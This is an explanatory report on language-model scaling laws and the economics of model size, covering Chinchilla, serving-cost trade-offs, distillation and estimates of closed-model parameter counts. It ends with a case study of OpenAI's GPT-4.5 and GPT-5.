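In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) trained over 400 models with 70 million to 16 billion parameters and fitted the Chinchilla law. It gives the error of a model with N parameters and D training tokens as E + A ÷ N^a + B ÷ D^b. The A term is the error from limited size, the B term is the error from limited training, and E is the error that remains because text is partly unpredictable. The exponents a and b are close, at about 0.34 and 0.28, so the best use of extra compute is to raise N and D in roughly equal proportion. The usual rule of thumb is 20 tokens per parameter.

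To test this, they trained Chinchilla with about the same compute as Gopher, an earlier model with 280 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens. Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens. It beat Gopher on a wide range of tests and needed only a quarter of the arithmetic to serve. In this case the smaller model did not perform worse, because the larger one had been trained on too little text. *Algorithmic progress in language models* estimates that switching from the old rule to the new one reduced compute by a factor of 1.75 for a model the size of GPT-2 and by a factor of four for one the size of PaLM.

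Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, worked out why the two laws disagreed. They reproduced the older result and then corrected its setup step by step, over more than 900 training runs. Kaplan and colleagues had left the model's last layer out of their compute count, which matters little for a large model but omits up to 90% of a tiny model's compute. They had also given every model the same long warmup (an opening phase in which the training algorithm takes smaller steps), and the best amount of training for many small models was shorter than the warmup. They had used one batch size for all models, so small models got only a few hundred updates.

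All of these choices made tiny models trained on a lot of text look best at small budgets. As a result, the fitted line rose too steeply and overestimated the best model size at large budgets. GPT-3 was more than a hundred times larger than any model used to fit that line. With these choices corrected, the exponent for size fell from about 0.84 to 0.50 on one of the two datasets, in agreement with Hoffmann and colleagues.

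### Adding the cost of serving

The Chinchilla law gives the lowest error for a fixed training budget. Sardana, Portes and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal*, turned the problem around. They fixed the error and looked for the model that takes the least compute to train and serve together. Training takes about 6 operations per parameter per token and serving about 2, so they minimised

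6 × N × (training tokens) + 2 × N × (served tokens)

over all the combinations of size and training text that give the required error. No general algebraic solution exists, but a computer finds the answer easily. If a developer expects to serve far fewer tokens than it trains on, the Chinchilla recipe is close to the best. As the number of served tokens grows, the best model gets smaller.

Suppose a developer wants the quality of a 30-billion-parameter Chinchilla-style model and expects to serve 10 trillion tokens over the model's life. With the constants that Sardana and colleagues use (E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, a = 0.336, b = 0.283), the comparison is:

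| | Chinchilla-style model | Smaller model trained for longer |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 30 billion | 13.6 billion |
| Training tokens | 1.56 trillion | 4.43 trillion |
| Error from limited size | 0.123 | 0.160 |
| Error from limited training | 0.146 | 0.108 |
| Total error, including the floor | 1.96 | 1.96 |
| Training compute (FLOP) | 2.8×10^23 | 3.6×10^23 |
| Serving compute (FLOP) | 6.0×10^23 | 2.7×10^23 |
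| Total compute (FLOP) | 8.8×10^23 | 6.3×10^23 |

The smaller model is less than half the size of the larger one. It takes 29% more compute to train but less than half as much to serve, so total compute falls by 28%.

If the developer expects to serve 100 trillion tokens, the formula gives a model of about 7.8 billion parameters trained on about 16 trillion tokens. Training it takes 2.7 times as much compute as training the 30-billion-parameter model, but total compute is 63% lower than with the larger model. Training's share of the total falls from 57% to 33% as demand rises tenfold to this level, because each further cut in size takes more extra text than the last. Erdil's allocation rule assumes a constant exchange rate between training and serving compute, which would keep the share the same.

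Counting operations understates the advantage of small models, because chips generating text spend much of their time waiting for memory. Sardana and colleagues therefore repeated the calculation in dollars. They assumed that training uses 50% of a chip's arithmetic capacity and generating text only 1%, and that an average request has 285 tokens, input and output combined. Under these assumptions, a developer that wants the same quality as before and expects 1.5 billion requests saves 17% by training a 16-billion-parameter model on 3.35 trillion tokens. The researchers concluded that about a billion requests are enough to justify training a smaller model for longer.

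That threshold is low. A billion such requests come to 285 billion tokens, and Meta's employees, who use 60 trillion a month, use that many in under four hours. But a busy provider that fills large batches uses much more than 1% of its chips' arithmetic capacity, so its threshold is higher.

### Testing the formula

For popular models the formula recommends hundreds or thousands of training tokens per parameter, but Hoffmann and colleagues had rarely gone beyond 100. Sardana and colleagues therefore trained 47 models of 150 million to 6 billion parameters on 10 to 10,000 tokens per parameter. The error kept falling as the number of tokens per parameter rose, without levelling off. This counts against an earlier suggestion that a model below about 30% of the Chinchilla size can't match a Chinchilla-size model, however much text it trains on. Scores on a broad set of question-answering tests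 improved as the error fell.

The experiments provide the least evidence at the high token-to-parameter ratios that matter most. Only the 150-million-parameter model reached 10,000 tokens per parameter. The 2.5-billion-parameter model stopped at 500, and the 6-billion-parameter model had a single run, at 20.

They also fitted the Chinchilla formula to their own data several times, starting with runs of up to 100 tokens per parameter and then adding longer ones. As they added longer runs, the curve became flatter and the estimated minimum loss rose from 0.17 to 1.45. A law fitted at ordinary ratios therefore overstates how much extra text helps a small model. The 13.6-billion-parameter model in the table has about 330 tokens per parameter, well above the ordinary range, so it would probably need more than 4.43 trillion tokens to match the larger model, and the true saving is probably below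 28%. No version of the curve fitted the longest runs of the 150-million-parameter model well. Developers already train at such high ratios. Meta trained Llama 3 8B on 15 trillion tokens, or about 1,900 per parameter.

The numbers should be treated as approximate for other reasons too. Sardana and colleagues report that a replication study, *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), found that the original confidence intervals were implausibly narrow and that the published constants were rounded enough to bias predictions. They acknowledge that their own 47 runs may be too few for a precise fit. Their calculation also assumes that the developer never runs out of new text.

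### Model shape and repeated attempts

Bian, Yan and Venkataraman (2025), in *Scaling Inference-Efficient Language Models*, object that nobody can forecast how many tokens a model will serve in its lifetime. They instead set limits on size, training text and response time, and add the model's shape to the scaling law. Layers run one after another, so response time grows in proportion to their number, while chips can do much of the work within a wide layer in parallel. Among open models of the same size, response times differed by up to 3.5 times. One model with about a billion parameters was slower than another with 14 billion.

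"Scaling Inference-Efficient Language Models" describes training 63 models, mostly with 80 to 339 million parameters, and multiplies the Chinchilla formula by a factor that depends on the ratio of a model's width to its number of layers. The new formula predicted the errors of larger test models better than the original did. The paper uses it to design Morph-1B, which answers 1.8 times faster than open models of similar size with about the same accuracy. However, the models were timed on one chip serving one user at a time. A provider with hundreds of users per batch pays mainly for reading parameters and doing arithmetic, and changing a model's shape doesn't reduce either by much. The result is therefore more useful to developers who want a faster model than to those who want cheaper tokens.

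A developer can also let a small model try each question several times. Roberts and colleagues recommended small, overtrained models for this approach, based on 106 trained models and a Chinchilla formula with an added term that shrinks as the number of attempts grows. The small models did better on all eight tasks they tested.

Most of the scores were very low, however. On OpenBookQA, a set of elementary science questions, the best overtrained model got 1.4% and the best Chinchilla-style model 0.3%. Extra attempts help most on questions that the small model already has a fair chance of answering. A model that is right one time in ten will be right at least once in 27 independent attempts about 94% of the time, compared with under 3% for a model that is right one time in a thousand. On hard questions, the developer would therefore need a better model.

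The small models' advantage also narrowed after fine-tuning, which is further training on examples of the task. On SciQ, another set of science questions, after one type of fine-tuning the best overtrained model scored 67% and the best Chinchilla-style model scored 58%. The best amount of overtraining fell too. This agrees with *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (2025), which reports that very long pre-training can make a model less adaptable, especially when the later task differs from the pre-training text, and warns that shrinking models for cheap deployment is likely to make the problem worse. Commercial models get a lot of post-training, so this is a drawback of overtraining that the serving formula leaves out.

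### Distillation

In ordinary pre-training, a model learns from the token that came next in the text. In distillation, a smaller model (the student) can learn from the probabilities that a larger one (the teacher) gives to every possible next token. Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues at Apple tested distillation in *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025), using models of 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters and up to 512 billion training tokens.

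If the teacher already exists, distillation gives a student of a given size a lower error than ordinary training with the same compute, but only up to a certain amount of compute. Beyond that threshold, ordinary training does as well or better. The threshold rises with the student's size, so larger students benefit over a wider range of compute. This may partly explain why earlier reports conflicted on whether distillation beats ordinary training. Distillation can reduce the compute needed to train a small model, but in these experiments it did not raise the performance limit set by the model's size.

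Beyond a certain point, improving the teacher made the student worse, an effect researchers call the capacity gap. As the teacher improved, its predictions differed more from the student's, and eventually the student could no longer benefit. Running a large teacher over trillions of tokens also takes a lot of compute. When Busbridge and colleagues counted the compute for both training and running the teacher, the best teacher was only slightly larger than the student. If a developer trains a teacher solely to produce one student, ordinary training gives a better model for the same total compute.

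On this evidence, a developer has little reason to train an enormous model just to distil one small one. It has more reason to if it will distil a whole family of models, sell access to the large model, or use it in research. However, the experiments measured only next-token error on web text. Developers can also train small models on a larger model's worked answers to difficult problems, and the experiments are weak evidence of how well that works.

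### Replacing pre-training with post-training

Another way to keep a model small is to use less computation for pre-training and more for reinforcement learning. OpenAI appears to have done something like this with GPT-5, whose training run was probably smaller than that of its predecessor, GPT-4.5. How far this approach can go depends on whether reinforcement learning teaches a model new abilities or only makes it more reliable at giving right answers it could already find occasionally. In the second case, pre-training would limit how capable the model could become.

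*Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) reviews conflicting evidence on whether reinforcement learning gives a model new abilities. In some studies, the base model, given enough attempts, solved about as many problems as the version trained with reinforcement learning. In others, models that had learned two skills separately went on to combine them for the first time. Qu argues that the answer depends on what the base model can already do, and tested this on three small models with artificial multi-step tasks. Some models could do every step reliably but learned nothing from reinforcement learning, because they never produced a complete solution and so never earned a reward. Once they had trained on a modest number of worked examples of the full task, reinforcement learning brought large gains.

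Shen and colleagues measured this dependence in chess experiments. A model's error after pre-training predicted its puzzle-solving after reinforcement learning, with a rank correlation of up to 0.99 in absolute value. Models with more pre-training also improved faster for each tenfold increase in reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning clearly raised the share of puzzles that a model solved on the first try. It did much less for the share solved in at least one of 16 tries, and more pre-training was often a better way to raise that share. On easy puzzles, reinforcement learning mostly strengthened correct moves that the model already preferred. On hard ones, it sometimes brought out a correct move that the model had almost never chosen, but it also strengthened wrong moves. The team found the same dependence on pre-training in a billion-parameter model that they trained on mathematics.

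*On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) similarly found in controlled tests that reinforcement learning carried over to unfamiliar kinds of problem only if pre-training had included at least a few of them. Adding a stage of training on relevant text between pre-training and reinforcement learning improved results on hard, unfamiliar problems by 10.8% over reinforcement learning alone, at the same compute. So a developer can move some of its budget out of pre-training, but the benefit depends on how good the pre-trained model is.

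The blogger tmychow argues in *Pre-training isn't dead, it’s just resting* that reinforcement learning improves a model in the areas it covers but can make it worse in others, so a developer whose customers want many different things has to pay for it many times. tmychow adds that a small model that thinks at length uses many tokens per answer, and at some point a larger model that needs fewer becomes cheaper to serve. This is an argument rather than an experiment, but it fits the test results in which models with more training compute needed about one-fourteenth as many tokens to reach the same score.

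### Where substitution fails

Factual knowledge is the best-documented weakness of small models. In *Compute Optimal Scaling of Skills*, Roberts, Chatterji and colleagues (2025) trained models of 40 million to 8 billion parameters at nine compute budgets and found the best size separately for factual questions and programming tasks. For a given amount of compute, factual questions favoured more parameters than the average-error curve indicates, while programming tasks favoured more training text. The difference remained after they adjusted for how much of the training text was relevant to each skill. They argue that a model needs more parameters to store facts because facts are harder to compress than code.

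This affects the calculation in the table because two models with the same average error can have different strengths. The smaller one, trained for longer, will probably know fewer facts and write better code. A developer that mainly sells a coding assistant loses less by shrinking its model than one whose customers ask about obscure history. A search tool may make up for some of the missing knowledge. The best model size also depends on the text used to measure error. At the smallest budget, changing that text changed the best number of parameters by more than 30%.

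The other weak point is the hardest tasks, because neither repeated attempts nor reinforcement learning can help much when a model almost never finds a correct solution. In chess, Shen and colleagues found that reinforcement learning led models to consider more candidate moves but not to look further ahead, and the models still struggled with lines of more than five moves. The researchers left the most difficult group of puzzles out of their overall scores because the models so rarely solved any.

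There is hardly any evidence about long inputs. Sardana and colleagues and Busbridge and colleagues both trained on sequences of at most 4,096 tokens, and Roberts and colleagues used 2,048. Software agents now work with inputs of more than 100,000 tokens, and these experiments can't show whether a small model that matches a larger one on short passages also matches it on inputs that long.

An even bigger gap separates these experiments from frontier models. Nearly all the models tested were dense, while many of the largest models on the market are mixtures of experts, whose total and active parameters can trade off against training text differently. Chinchilla, the largest run described here, took about 6×10^23 FLOP, some 850 times less than the estimate for Grok 4, and most of the others took a tiny fraction of what Chinchilla did. The first scaling law failed across a smaller gap, when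 developers applied it to models about a hundred times larger than the ones it came from. Several teams using different methods found that heavy use favours smaller models trained for longer, so the direction of the newer results is well supported. But experiments of this size can't settle how small a frontier model can get before it loses something that customers will pay for.

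## Observed sizes and training compute of released models since 2023

Commercial models are the best evidence of what developers build when they have to pay for serving as well as training. But OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not publish the sizes of their leading models, so outsiders have to estimate them from the models' speed and price, or from how much text or how many facts they have memorised.

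### Estimating size from speed and price

A developer that sells tokens at a given price for a long time can usually serve them for less, so the price is an upper limit on serving cost. The faster each user receives tokens, the less data the chips can read per step. An outsider can then assume a chip type and rental rate and calculate the largest model that fits within both limits.

Erdil's *Frontier language models have become much smaller* (2024) applies this method to the leading models of December 2024:

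| Model | Price per million output tokens | Tokens per second for each user | Estimated total parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | $60 | not stated | 1.8 trillion |
| GPT-4 Turbo | $30 | at most about 55 | not estimated |
| GPT-4o (November 2024 version) | $10 | 100–150 | about 200 billion |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $15 | about 60 | about 400 billion |

The figure for GPT-4 comes from a leaked architecture that OpenAI never confirmed. Erdil calculated the lowest cost of serving GPT-4 and scaled-down copies of it at each speed, using Nvidia's H200 chips at $3 an hour. Only copies much smaller than GPT-4 could comfortably exceed 100 tokens a second per user. After allowing for a markup, he estimated that GPT-4o was about an eighth of GPT-4's size, or roughly 200 billion parameters. He warned that this could easily be off by a factor of 2, so the range is 100 to 400 billion.

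A cruder check uses the rule that a model's shortest step time grows with the square root of its number of parameters. GPT-4 Turbo's 55 tokens a second is close to the limit of 56 that Erdil later calculated for GPT-4 on H100 chips. GPT-4o ran 1.8 to 2.7 times as fast, which by this rule makes it 3.3 to 7.4 times smaller, or about 240 to 540 billion parameters. This assumes that OpenAI ran both models near their top speed with the same chips and software. Speculative decoding alone can triple decoding speed, so it could account for the whole difference in speed if OpenAI introduced it between the two models.

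Markups are an even bigger problem for estimating a model's size from its price. At $10 per million tokens, a developer with a gross margin of 20% spends $8 on serving and one with a margin of 80% spends $2. If serving cost is proportional to size, the first developer's model is four times as large as the second's, although the price is the same. Erdil thought that a very well optimised provider might break even serving the original GPT-4 at Claude 3.5 Sonnet's speed and price. His estimate of 400 billion parameters for Sonnet is based largely on a guess that Anthropic charged well above its costs, though he also took into account that Sonnet barely slowed down on inputs of 100,000 tokens.

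A model's price can change greatly without any change in its size. PitchBook (2026), a financial data firm, listed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna at $6 per million output tokens and GPT-5.6 Sol at $30 on 17 July. *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (2026) reports that the prices were $1.20 and $20 by 24 September. Unless OpenAI had put different models behind the same names, an outsider estimating size from price alone would have wrongly concluded that Luna had shrunk to a fifth of its size in ten weeks. Developers also structure their prices differently. OpenAI charges more per token for requests with over 272,000 input tokens, while Anthropic charges the same rate at any length. Epoch AI cautions that prices need not reflect the cost of serving.

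The strongest evidence that models could shrink comes from models whose sizes are published. Mistral Large 2, with 123 billion parameters, and Llama 3.3, with 70 billion, both score higher than the original GPT-4 on a quality index that the testing firm Artificial Analysis compiles from many benchmarks. So by the end of 2024, a developer could match GPT-4 with a far smaller model, whatever the true size of GPT-4o.

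### Erdil's four causes

Erdil attributed the shrinkage to a jump in demand, the rise of reasoning models, a change of scaling law, and synthetic data. Only the first two relate to the cost of serving.

Demand surged after OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022 and GPT-4 in March 2023, and probably far exceeded what providers had planned for. Until then, developers had chosen model sizes to minimise training compute, but the surge gave them a reason to overtrain smaller models. Meta's Llama 3 70B, for example, has the same number of parameters as Llama 2 70B but took much more compute to train. Erdil also thought that OpenAI and Anthropic had probably distilled GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet from larger models, but Amodei has since said that Sonnet's training did not involve any larger or more expensive model.

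Reasoning models added to the pressure to make serving faster and cheaper. A model used to be fast enough if it generated text as quickly as people read. If a model writes ten hidden tokens for every one the user sees, it has to run much faster to keep the user from waiting, and the provider pays to generate eleven tokens for each visible one.

The other two causes could have operated even if serving had cost nothing. Developers who switched from the Kaplan law to the Chinchilla law made smaller models simply to get the most from their training budgets. Synthetic data is text that a model generates for use in training. Generating it takes compute, so a developer can use far more compute per training token without making the model larger. The cost of running models still matters here, but the cost of generating the data does not grow with the number of customers.

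A rough calculation suggests how much the change of scaling law could explain. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4o took 3.8×10^25 FLOP to train. At Chinchilla's 20 tokens per parameter, a dense model trained with that much compute would have about 560 billion parameters. If GPT-4o instead had 200 billion, it would have trained on about 32 trillion tokens, or 160 per parameter. Llama 3.1 405B took the same amount of compute and trained on about 38 tokens per parameter. This difference fits the serving-cost explanation, because Meta gave its model away and other firms paid much of the cost of serving it, while OpenAI had to serve GPT-4o itself.

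The evidence that GPT-4o was overtrained is weak, though. Epoch AI inferred the model's training compute from its benchmark scores, a method whose estimates are off by a factor of 2.2 on average. If the true compute was 2.2 times lower and the model was twice as large as Erdil thought, GPT-4o was trained on about 18 tokens per parameter and was not overtrained.

### Why size, price and date cannot settle the cause

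Charts of closed models often show size and price falling together over time. When the sizes are estimated from prices, part of that correlation is circular. Premoli, Foà and Bertolotti, in *Estimating the Scale of Closed-Source Large Language Models from API Pricing*, avoided this problem by using models of known size, and found that the price of input tokens tends to rise with the number of parameters. But most models of known size are open-weight, so many firms can compete to serve them. The relationship may not hold for a closed model with only one seller.

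Release dates also do little to separate the causes, because demand surged, the Chinchilla law spread, chips improved and reasoning models appeared within about three years. Improved chips lower prices at any size, and the other three favour smaller models, so a single downward trend can't show how much each contributed. Separating them would require comparing developers that had similar chips and knowledge at the same time but faced very different demand. The comparison between Meta and OpenAI comes closest, but it rests on two models.

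The record also leaves out models that developers trained but did not release, so developers' largest models could have grown even if released models got smaller.

### Published sizes grew again in 2026

The sizes of open-weight models don't have to be estimated. *Inferring the Size of Large Language Models From Popular Text Memorization* (Nikolić, 2026) and *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Bojie Li, 2026) collected many published sizes to calibrate methods for estimating those of closed models. Bojie Li, chief scientist of the startup Pine AI, is not the Li at Epoch AI. *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the size of Kimi K2, from the Chinese lab Moonshot AI, and Moonshot's own documentation, *Kimi K3*, gives the size of its successor. All the models below are mixtures of experts.

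| Developer | Earlier model | Later model | Growth in total parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot | Kimi K2: 1.04 trillion (32.6 billion active) | Kimi K3: 2.8 trillion (104 billion active) | 2.7× |
| DeepSeek | V3.1: 670 billion | V4 Pro: 1.6 trillion | 2.4× |
| Z.ai | GLM-4.5: 355 billion | GLM-5: 744 billion | 2.1× |
| Alibaba | Qwen3: 235 billion (22 billion active) | Qwen3.5: 397 billion (17 billion active) | 1.7× |

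In July 2026, Moonshot released Kimi K3 and Alibaba previewed Qwen 3.8, with 2.4 trillion parameters, according to the investor Tomasz Tunguz. Both are larger than GPT-4 reportedly is, so the trend toward smaller models that began in 2023 did not last, at least among models whose sizes are published.

Active parameters, the ones a model uses for each token, have not grown in step with total parameters. Alibaba's model grew by two thirds in total but used fewer parameters per token. Kimi K3 has 16 times as many parameters as GPT-3, released in 2020, but does about 40% less arithmetic per token. GPT-3 was dense and used all 175 billion of its parameters for every token, while K3 uses 104 billion. Developers have mostly been adding parameters that are not used for every token, which a busy provider can serve cheaply in large batches.

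Moonshot also had a reason unrelated to serving to build a larger model. According to Neurohive's *Kimi K3 Review*, the lab's researchers argued that open models had stayed at around a trillion parameters while reinforcement learning advanced, and that improving post-training without a larger foundation would reach a limit. After K3, Moonshot went back to post-training. The Chinese news site ITHome (2026) reported that Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights Moonshot published in November 2026, has the same total and active parameter counts as K3. Moonshot improved it through large-scale reinforcement learning and replaced some attention layers to make long inputs cheaper. K3.1 Pro scored +5.1% on Agent Arena, which measures how well models handle real users' tasks compared with the average model, while K3 scored +0.9%.

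### Estimating size from memorised text and facts

A model can store only a limited amount of text and facts, so how much it has memorised gives a clue to its size without assumptions about chips or markups. Nikolić had models predict the next word in passages from 37 famous texts, such as *Alice in Wonderland*, and fitted a curve to the results from 19 dense models of known size. For closed models he gives only lower bounds, including 433 billion parameters for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and 111 billion each for GPT-4o and the much newer GPT-5.4.

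All 16 of Nikolić's lower bounds for open-weight mixtures of experts were correct, but some were very loose. Xiaomi's MiMo v2 Pro has a trillion parameters, and his bound for it was 111 billion. Nikolić concludes that some developers have let their models grow while others have kept to a strict ceiling, but bounds this loose can't show that a developer kept to a ceiling. For example, GPT-5.4 could be several times larger than GPT-4o and still have the same bound.

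Bojie Li's test has 1,400 factual questions, from well-known facts to the research fields of obscure computer scientists. Among 93 open-weight models, each tenfold increase in total parameters added about 16 percentage points to the score. Total parameters predicted the scores better than active ones, so this method measures a different quantity from serving speed, which depends heavily on the active parameters. His estimates for closed models, with 90% prediction intervals, include:

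| Model | Score | Estimated total parameters | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 82.6% | 4.7 trillion | 1.5–15.1 trillion |
| Claude Fable 5 | 80.5% | 3.5 trillion | 1.1–11.2 trillion |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79.5% | 3.0 trillion | 0.9–9.6 trillion |
| GPT-5 | 76.5% | 2.0 trillion | 0.6–6.3 trillion |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 75.1% | 1.6 trillion | 0.5–5.1 trillion |

These estimates are very sensitive to small errors, because a difference of five percentage points in score corresponds to a doubling in size. Models that often decline to answer also score too low, so their sizes are underestimated. The estimate for Opus 4.8 is 236 billion parameters, about a seventh of the estimate for Opus 4.6, and Bojie Li attributes the drop to more frequent refusals. Above a trillion parameters, his curve is based on only two models of known size.

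The paper's first version estimated GPT-5.5 at 9.7 trillion parameters. Benjamin and Lawrence reran the analysis in *Sanity-checking "Incompressible Knowledge Probes"* and found that, contrary to the paper's text, the code rounded negative scores up to zero, which inflated small models' scores. They also found that about 9% of the questions were ambiguous or had wrong answers. Fixing both problems reduced the estimate to 1.5 trillion, which they presented as evidence that such estimates are unreliable, not as the true size. Bojie Li then removed many of the faulty questions and stopped penalising wrong answers, which gave the 4.7 trillion in the table. The largest of these three estimates is more than six times the smallest.

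The scores are more useful for comparing models from the same developer. GPT-4 scored 68.6% and GPT-4o 65.4%, which correspond to about 630 and 390 billion parameters on Bojie Li's curve. By this measure GPT-4 was only about 1.6 times as large as GPT-4o, whereas Erdil had estimated a ninefold difference. OpenAI may have trained GPT-4 on too little text to fill its 1.8 trillion parameters with facts, or the reduction in size may have been smaller than estimates based on speed and price.

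GPT-5.5 Pro costs $180 per million output tokens, six times as much as GPT-5.5, but scores less than one point higher on the test. The higher price probably reflects the extra computation Pro does for each answer and has little to do with the model's size.

### The largest training runs

Training compute followed a different path from size. Epoch AI estimates that training took about 2.1×10^25 FLOP for GPT-4, 2.2×10^25 for GPT-4 Turbo and 3.8×10^25 for GPT-4o. That would be an 80% rise from GPT-4 to GPT-4o, during the period when Erdil thought the models shrank ninefold, but the rise is within the method's error. The evidence is clearer for xAI, whose chips and training times are better documented. In February 2025 its Grok 3, at about 4.6×10^26 FLOP, became the first model in Epoch AI's data to exceed 10^26. Grok 4 followed in July with about 5×10^26, some 24 times GPT-4's total.

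Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), updated in November, still estimates that training compute among the top five models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, or about 10,000-fold in total. But in 2026 Epoch AI still listed Grok 4 as the largest known training run. Had the record grown fivefold a year since Grok 4, it would have reached about 5×10^27 FLOP by December 2026, and Epoch AI has published no estimate near that. Known training costs have also fallen short of the trend. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* uses Epoch AI's data up to July 2026 and finds that the most expensive known run cost roughly ten times as much as GPT-4's. At the 3.5-fold annual growth in *Trends in AI*, it would have cost about 65 times as much.

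Either the largest training runs have grown more slowly since mid-2025, or developers have stopped releasing enough detail for outsiders to estimate their size. Public information is not enough to tell which, and the long-run trend helps little because most of its data come from earlier years.

A lack of hardware does not obviously explain a slowdown. In December 2025 the largest data centre could already do more than 20 training runs the size of GPT-4's each month, according to *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* (Lee, 2025). The largest now, Colossus 2 in Memphis, is equivalent to about 1.5 million H100 chips. If each does 10^15 operations a second and the site uses 40% of that capacity, it could repeat Grok 4's run in about ten days. In 90 days it could complete a run of nearly 5×10^27 FLOP, which is about where the fivefold trend would be. Its owner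 could not use those chips for experiments or customers during the run.

### How Erdil's forecasts have fared

In December 2024, Erdil expected models to stop shrinking, because the switch to the Chinchilla scaling law could happen only once and he doubted that demand would jump as sharply again. He also thought better chips would make larger models affordable. He expected the next generation of models in the first half of 2025 and gave an 80% chance that most of them would have more parameters than GPT-4.

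The forecast was wrong at the time for open-weight models. DeepSeek's V3.1 and Kimi K2 both had well under 1.8 trillion parameters, and open models passed that size only in mid-2026. For closed models, the evidence is mixed. Bojie Li's central estimates for GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro are above 1.8 trillion, but his intervals extend far below it. If Benjamin and Lawrence's estimate of 1.5 trillion for GPT-5.5 were right, the lower-scoring GPT-5 would presumably be smaller than GPT-4. But GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro both scored 8 to 11 points above GPT-4 on the same factual test, which would make them three to five times larger on Bojie Li's curve. The forecast probably came true for the leading closed models, but this is too uncertain to count as a clear success for a forecast first made with 80% confidence.

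Erdil also gave a 60% chance that sizes would grow less than tenfold in the three years after those models came out, to about mid-2028. Tenfold in three years is about 2.2-fold a year. Moonshot's models grew faster than that between K2 and K3, by 2.7-fold, but in one jump after a year at around a trillion parameters, and K3.1 Pro was no larger than K3. The estimates for GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 differ 2.4-fold, which is well within their error. If next-generation models started at about 2 trillion parameters, tenfold growth would mean a model of 20 trillion, and even Bojie Li's first estimate for GPT-5.5, 9.7 trillion, was less than half of that.

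He expected a limit because of cost. He calculated that 2024 chips could serve a model with 100 trillion parameters at 10 to 20 tokens a second for about $3,000 per million output tokens, so an answer with 10,000 reasoning tokens would cost $30. He guessed that for most customers, a model with 1 to 10 trillion parameters, given more reasoning tokens, would be better value. He called this speculation, but the largest models of 2026 appear to be in that range.

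## Case: OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and its smaller successor, GPT-5

It is rarely possible to tell from a model's size and price why its developer chose them, but OpenAI publicly gave some of its reasons in 2025. That year it released GPT-4.5, its largest model, and stopped selling it to software developers less than five months later. Its next flagship, GPT-5, cost customers a small fraction as much and probably took less compute to train.

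### The release of GPT-4.5

On 27 February 2025, OpenAI released GPT-4.5 as a research preview to developers and Pro subscribers. *Introducing GPT‑4.5* (2025) described it as OpenAI's largest and best model for chat so far. OpenAI had pre-trained it with more compute and data, and it answered without reasoning step by step first, unlike o1 and o3-mini. OpenAI expected larger pre-trained models to serve as a better base for reasoning. According to VentureBeat, OpenAI's researchers said they had pre-trained GPT-4.5 in several data centres at once, partly on data that smaller models had generated.

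GPT-4.5 did well on factual knowledge, answering 62.5% of the short questions in SimpleQA correctly, against 38.2% for GPT-4o. This fits the experiments in which more parameters helped with factual questions, although OpenAI had also changed its training methods, so size may not explain the whole gain. Human testers preferred GPT-4.5's answers to GPT-4o's 57–63% of the time, depending on the kind of request. GPT-4.5 was weaker on problems that reward long reasoning. On SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether models can fix real faults in software projects, it scored 38.0%, against 30.7% for GPT-4o and 61.0% for o3-mini, a much cheaper reasoning model.

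OpenAI charged developers $75 per million input tokens and $150 per million output tokens to use GPT-4.5 through its application programming interface (API), which lets their software send requests to the model (OpenAI, *GPT-4.5 Preview (Deprecated)*). That was 30 times GPT-4o's price for input and 15 times its price for output. GPT-4.5 was also slow. The programmer Willison waited 112 seconds for it to write the code for one simple drawing (*Initial impressions of GPT-4.5*).

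GPT-4.5 was priced at 15 to 30 times as much per token as GPT-4o, but it was not necessarily that much larger. A model with few users runs in small batches, which raises the cost of each token, and OpenAI had a reason to discourage heavy use. On launch day, Quartz reported, its chief executive, Sam Altman, called the model "giant" and "expensive" and said the company was out of GPUs, the chips that run its models, so subscribers on the cheaper Plus plan would have to wait.

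OpenAI said in its launch post that GPT-4.5 was too expensive to replace GPT-4o. It also said it had not decided whether to keep the model in the API, because it had to balance supporting current models with building future ones.

### Withdrawal and cheaper models

On 14 April 2025, less than seven weeks after releasing GPT-4.5, OpenAI launched GPT-4.1 and announced that it would remove GPT-4.5 from the API on 14 July. OpenAI's *Deprecations* page gives the same dates and recommends GPT-4.1 as the replacement. OpenAI explained in *Introducing GPT‑4.1 in the API* that the new model performed as well or better on many important tasks, with much lower cost and latency. A spokesperson gave another reason in TechCrunch's *OpenAI plans to phase out GPT-4.5*, saying the withdrawal was "to prioritize building future models". Paying ChatGPT users kept access to GPT-4.5 for the time being.

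GPT-5 followed on 7 August 2025, at the prices listed in OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5 for developers* (2025). The table compares the four models using OpenAI's own test results.

| | GPT-4o (November 2024 version) | GPT-4.5 | GPT-4.1 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price per million input tokens | $2.50 | $75 | $2 | $1.25 |
| Price per million output tokens | $10 | $150 | $8 | $10 |
| SWE-bench Verified (coding) | 33.2% | 38.0% | 54.6% | 74.9% |
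| GPQA Diamond (science questions) | 46.0% | 69.5% | 66.3% | 85.7% |
| OpenAI's test of hard instructions | 29.2% | 54.0% | 49.1% | 64.0% |

OpenAI's announcement said GPT-4.1 led GPT-4.5 in coding by 26.6 percentage points, but the scores in the same post differ by only 16.6. GPT-4.5 was still slightly ahead of GPT-4.1, its replacement, on science questions and following instructions. Some developers objected when OpenAI removed GPT-4.5, and VentureBeat quoted one who called it OpenAI's best non-reasoning model. But few customers would pay 37 times as much per input token and 19 times as much per output token for a lead of three to five points.

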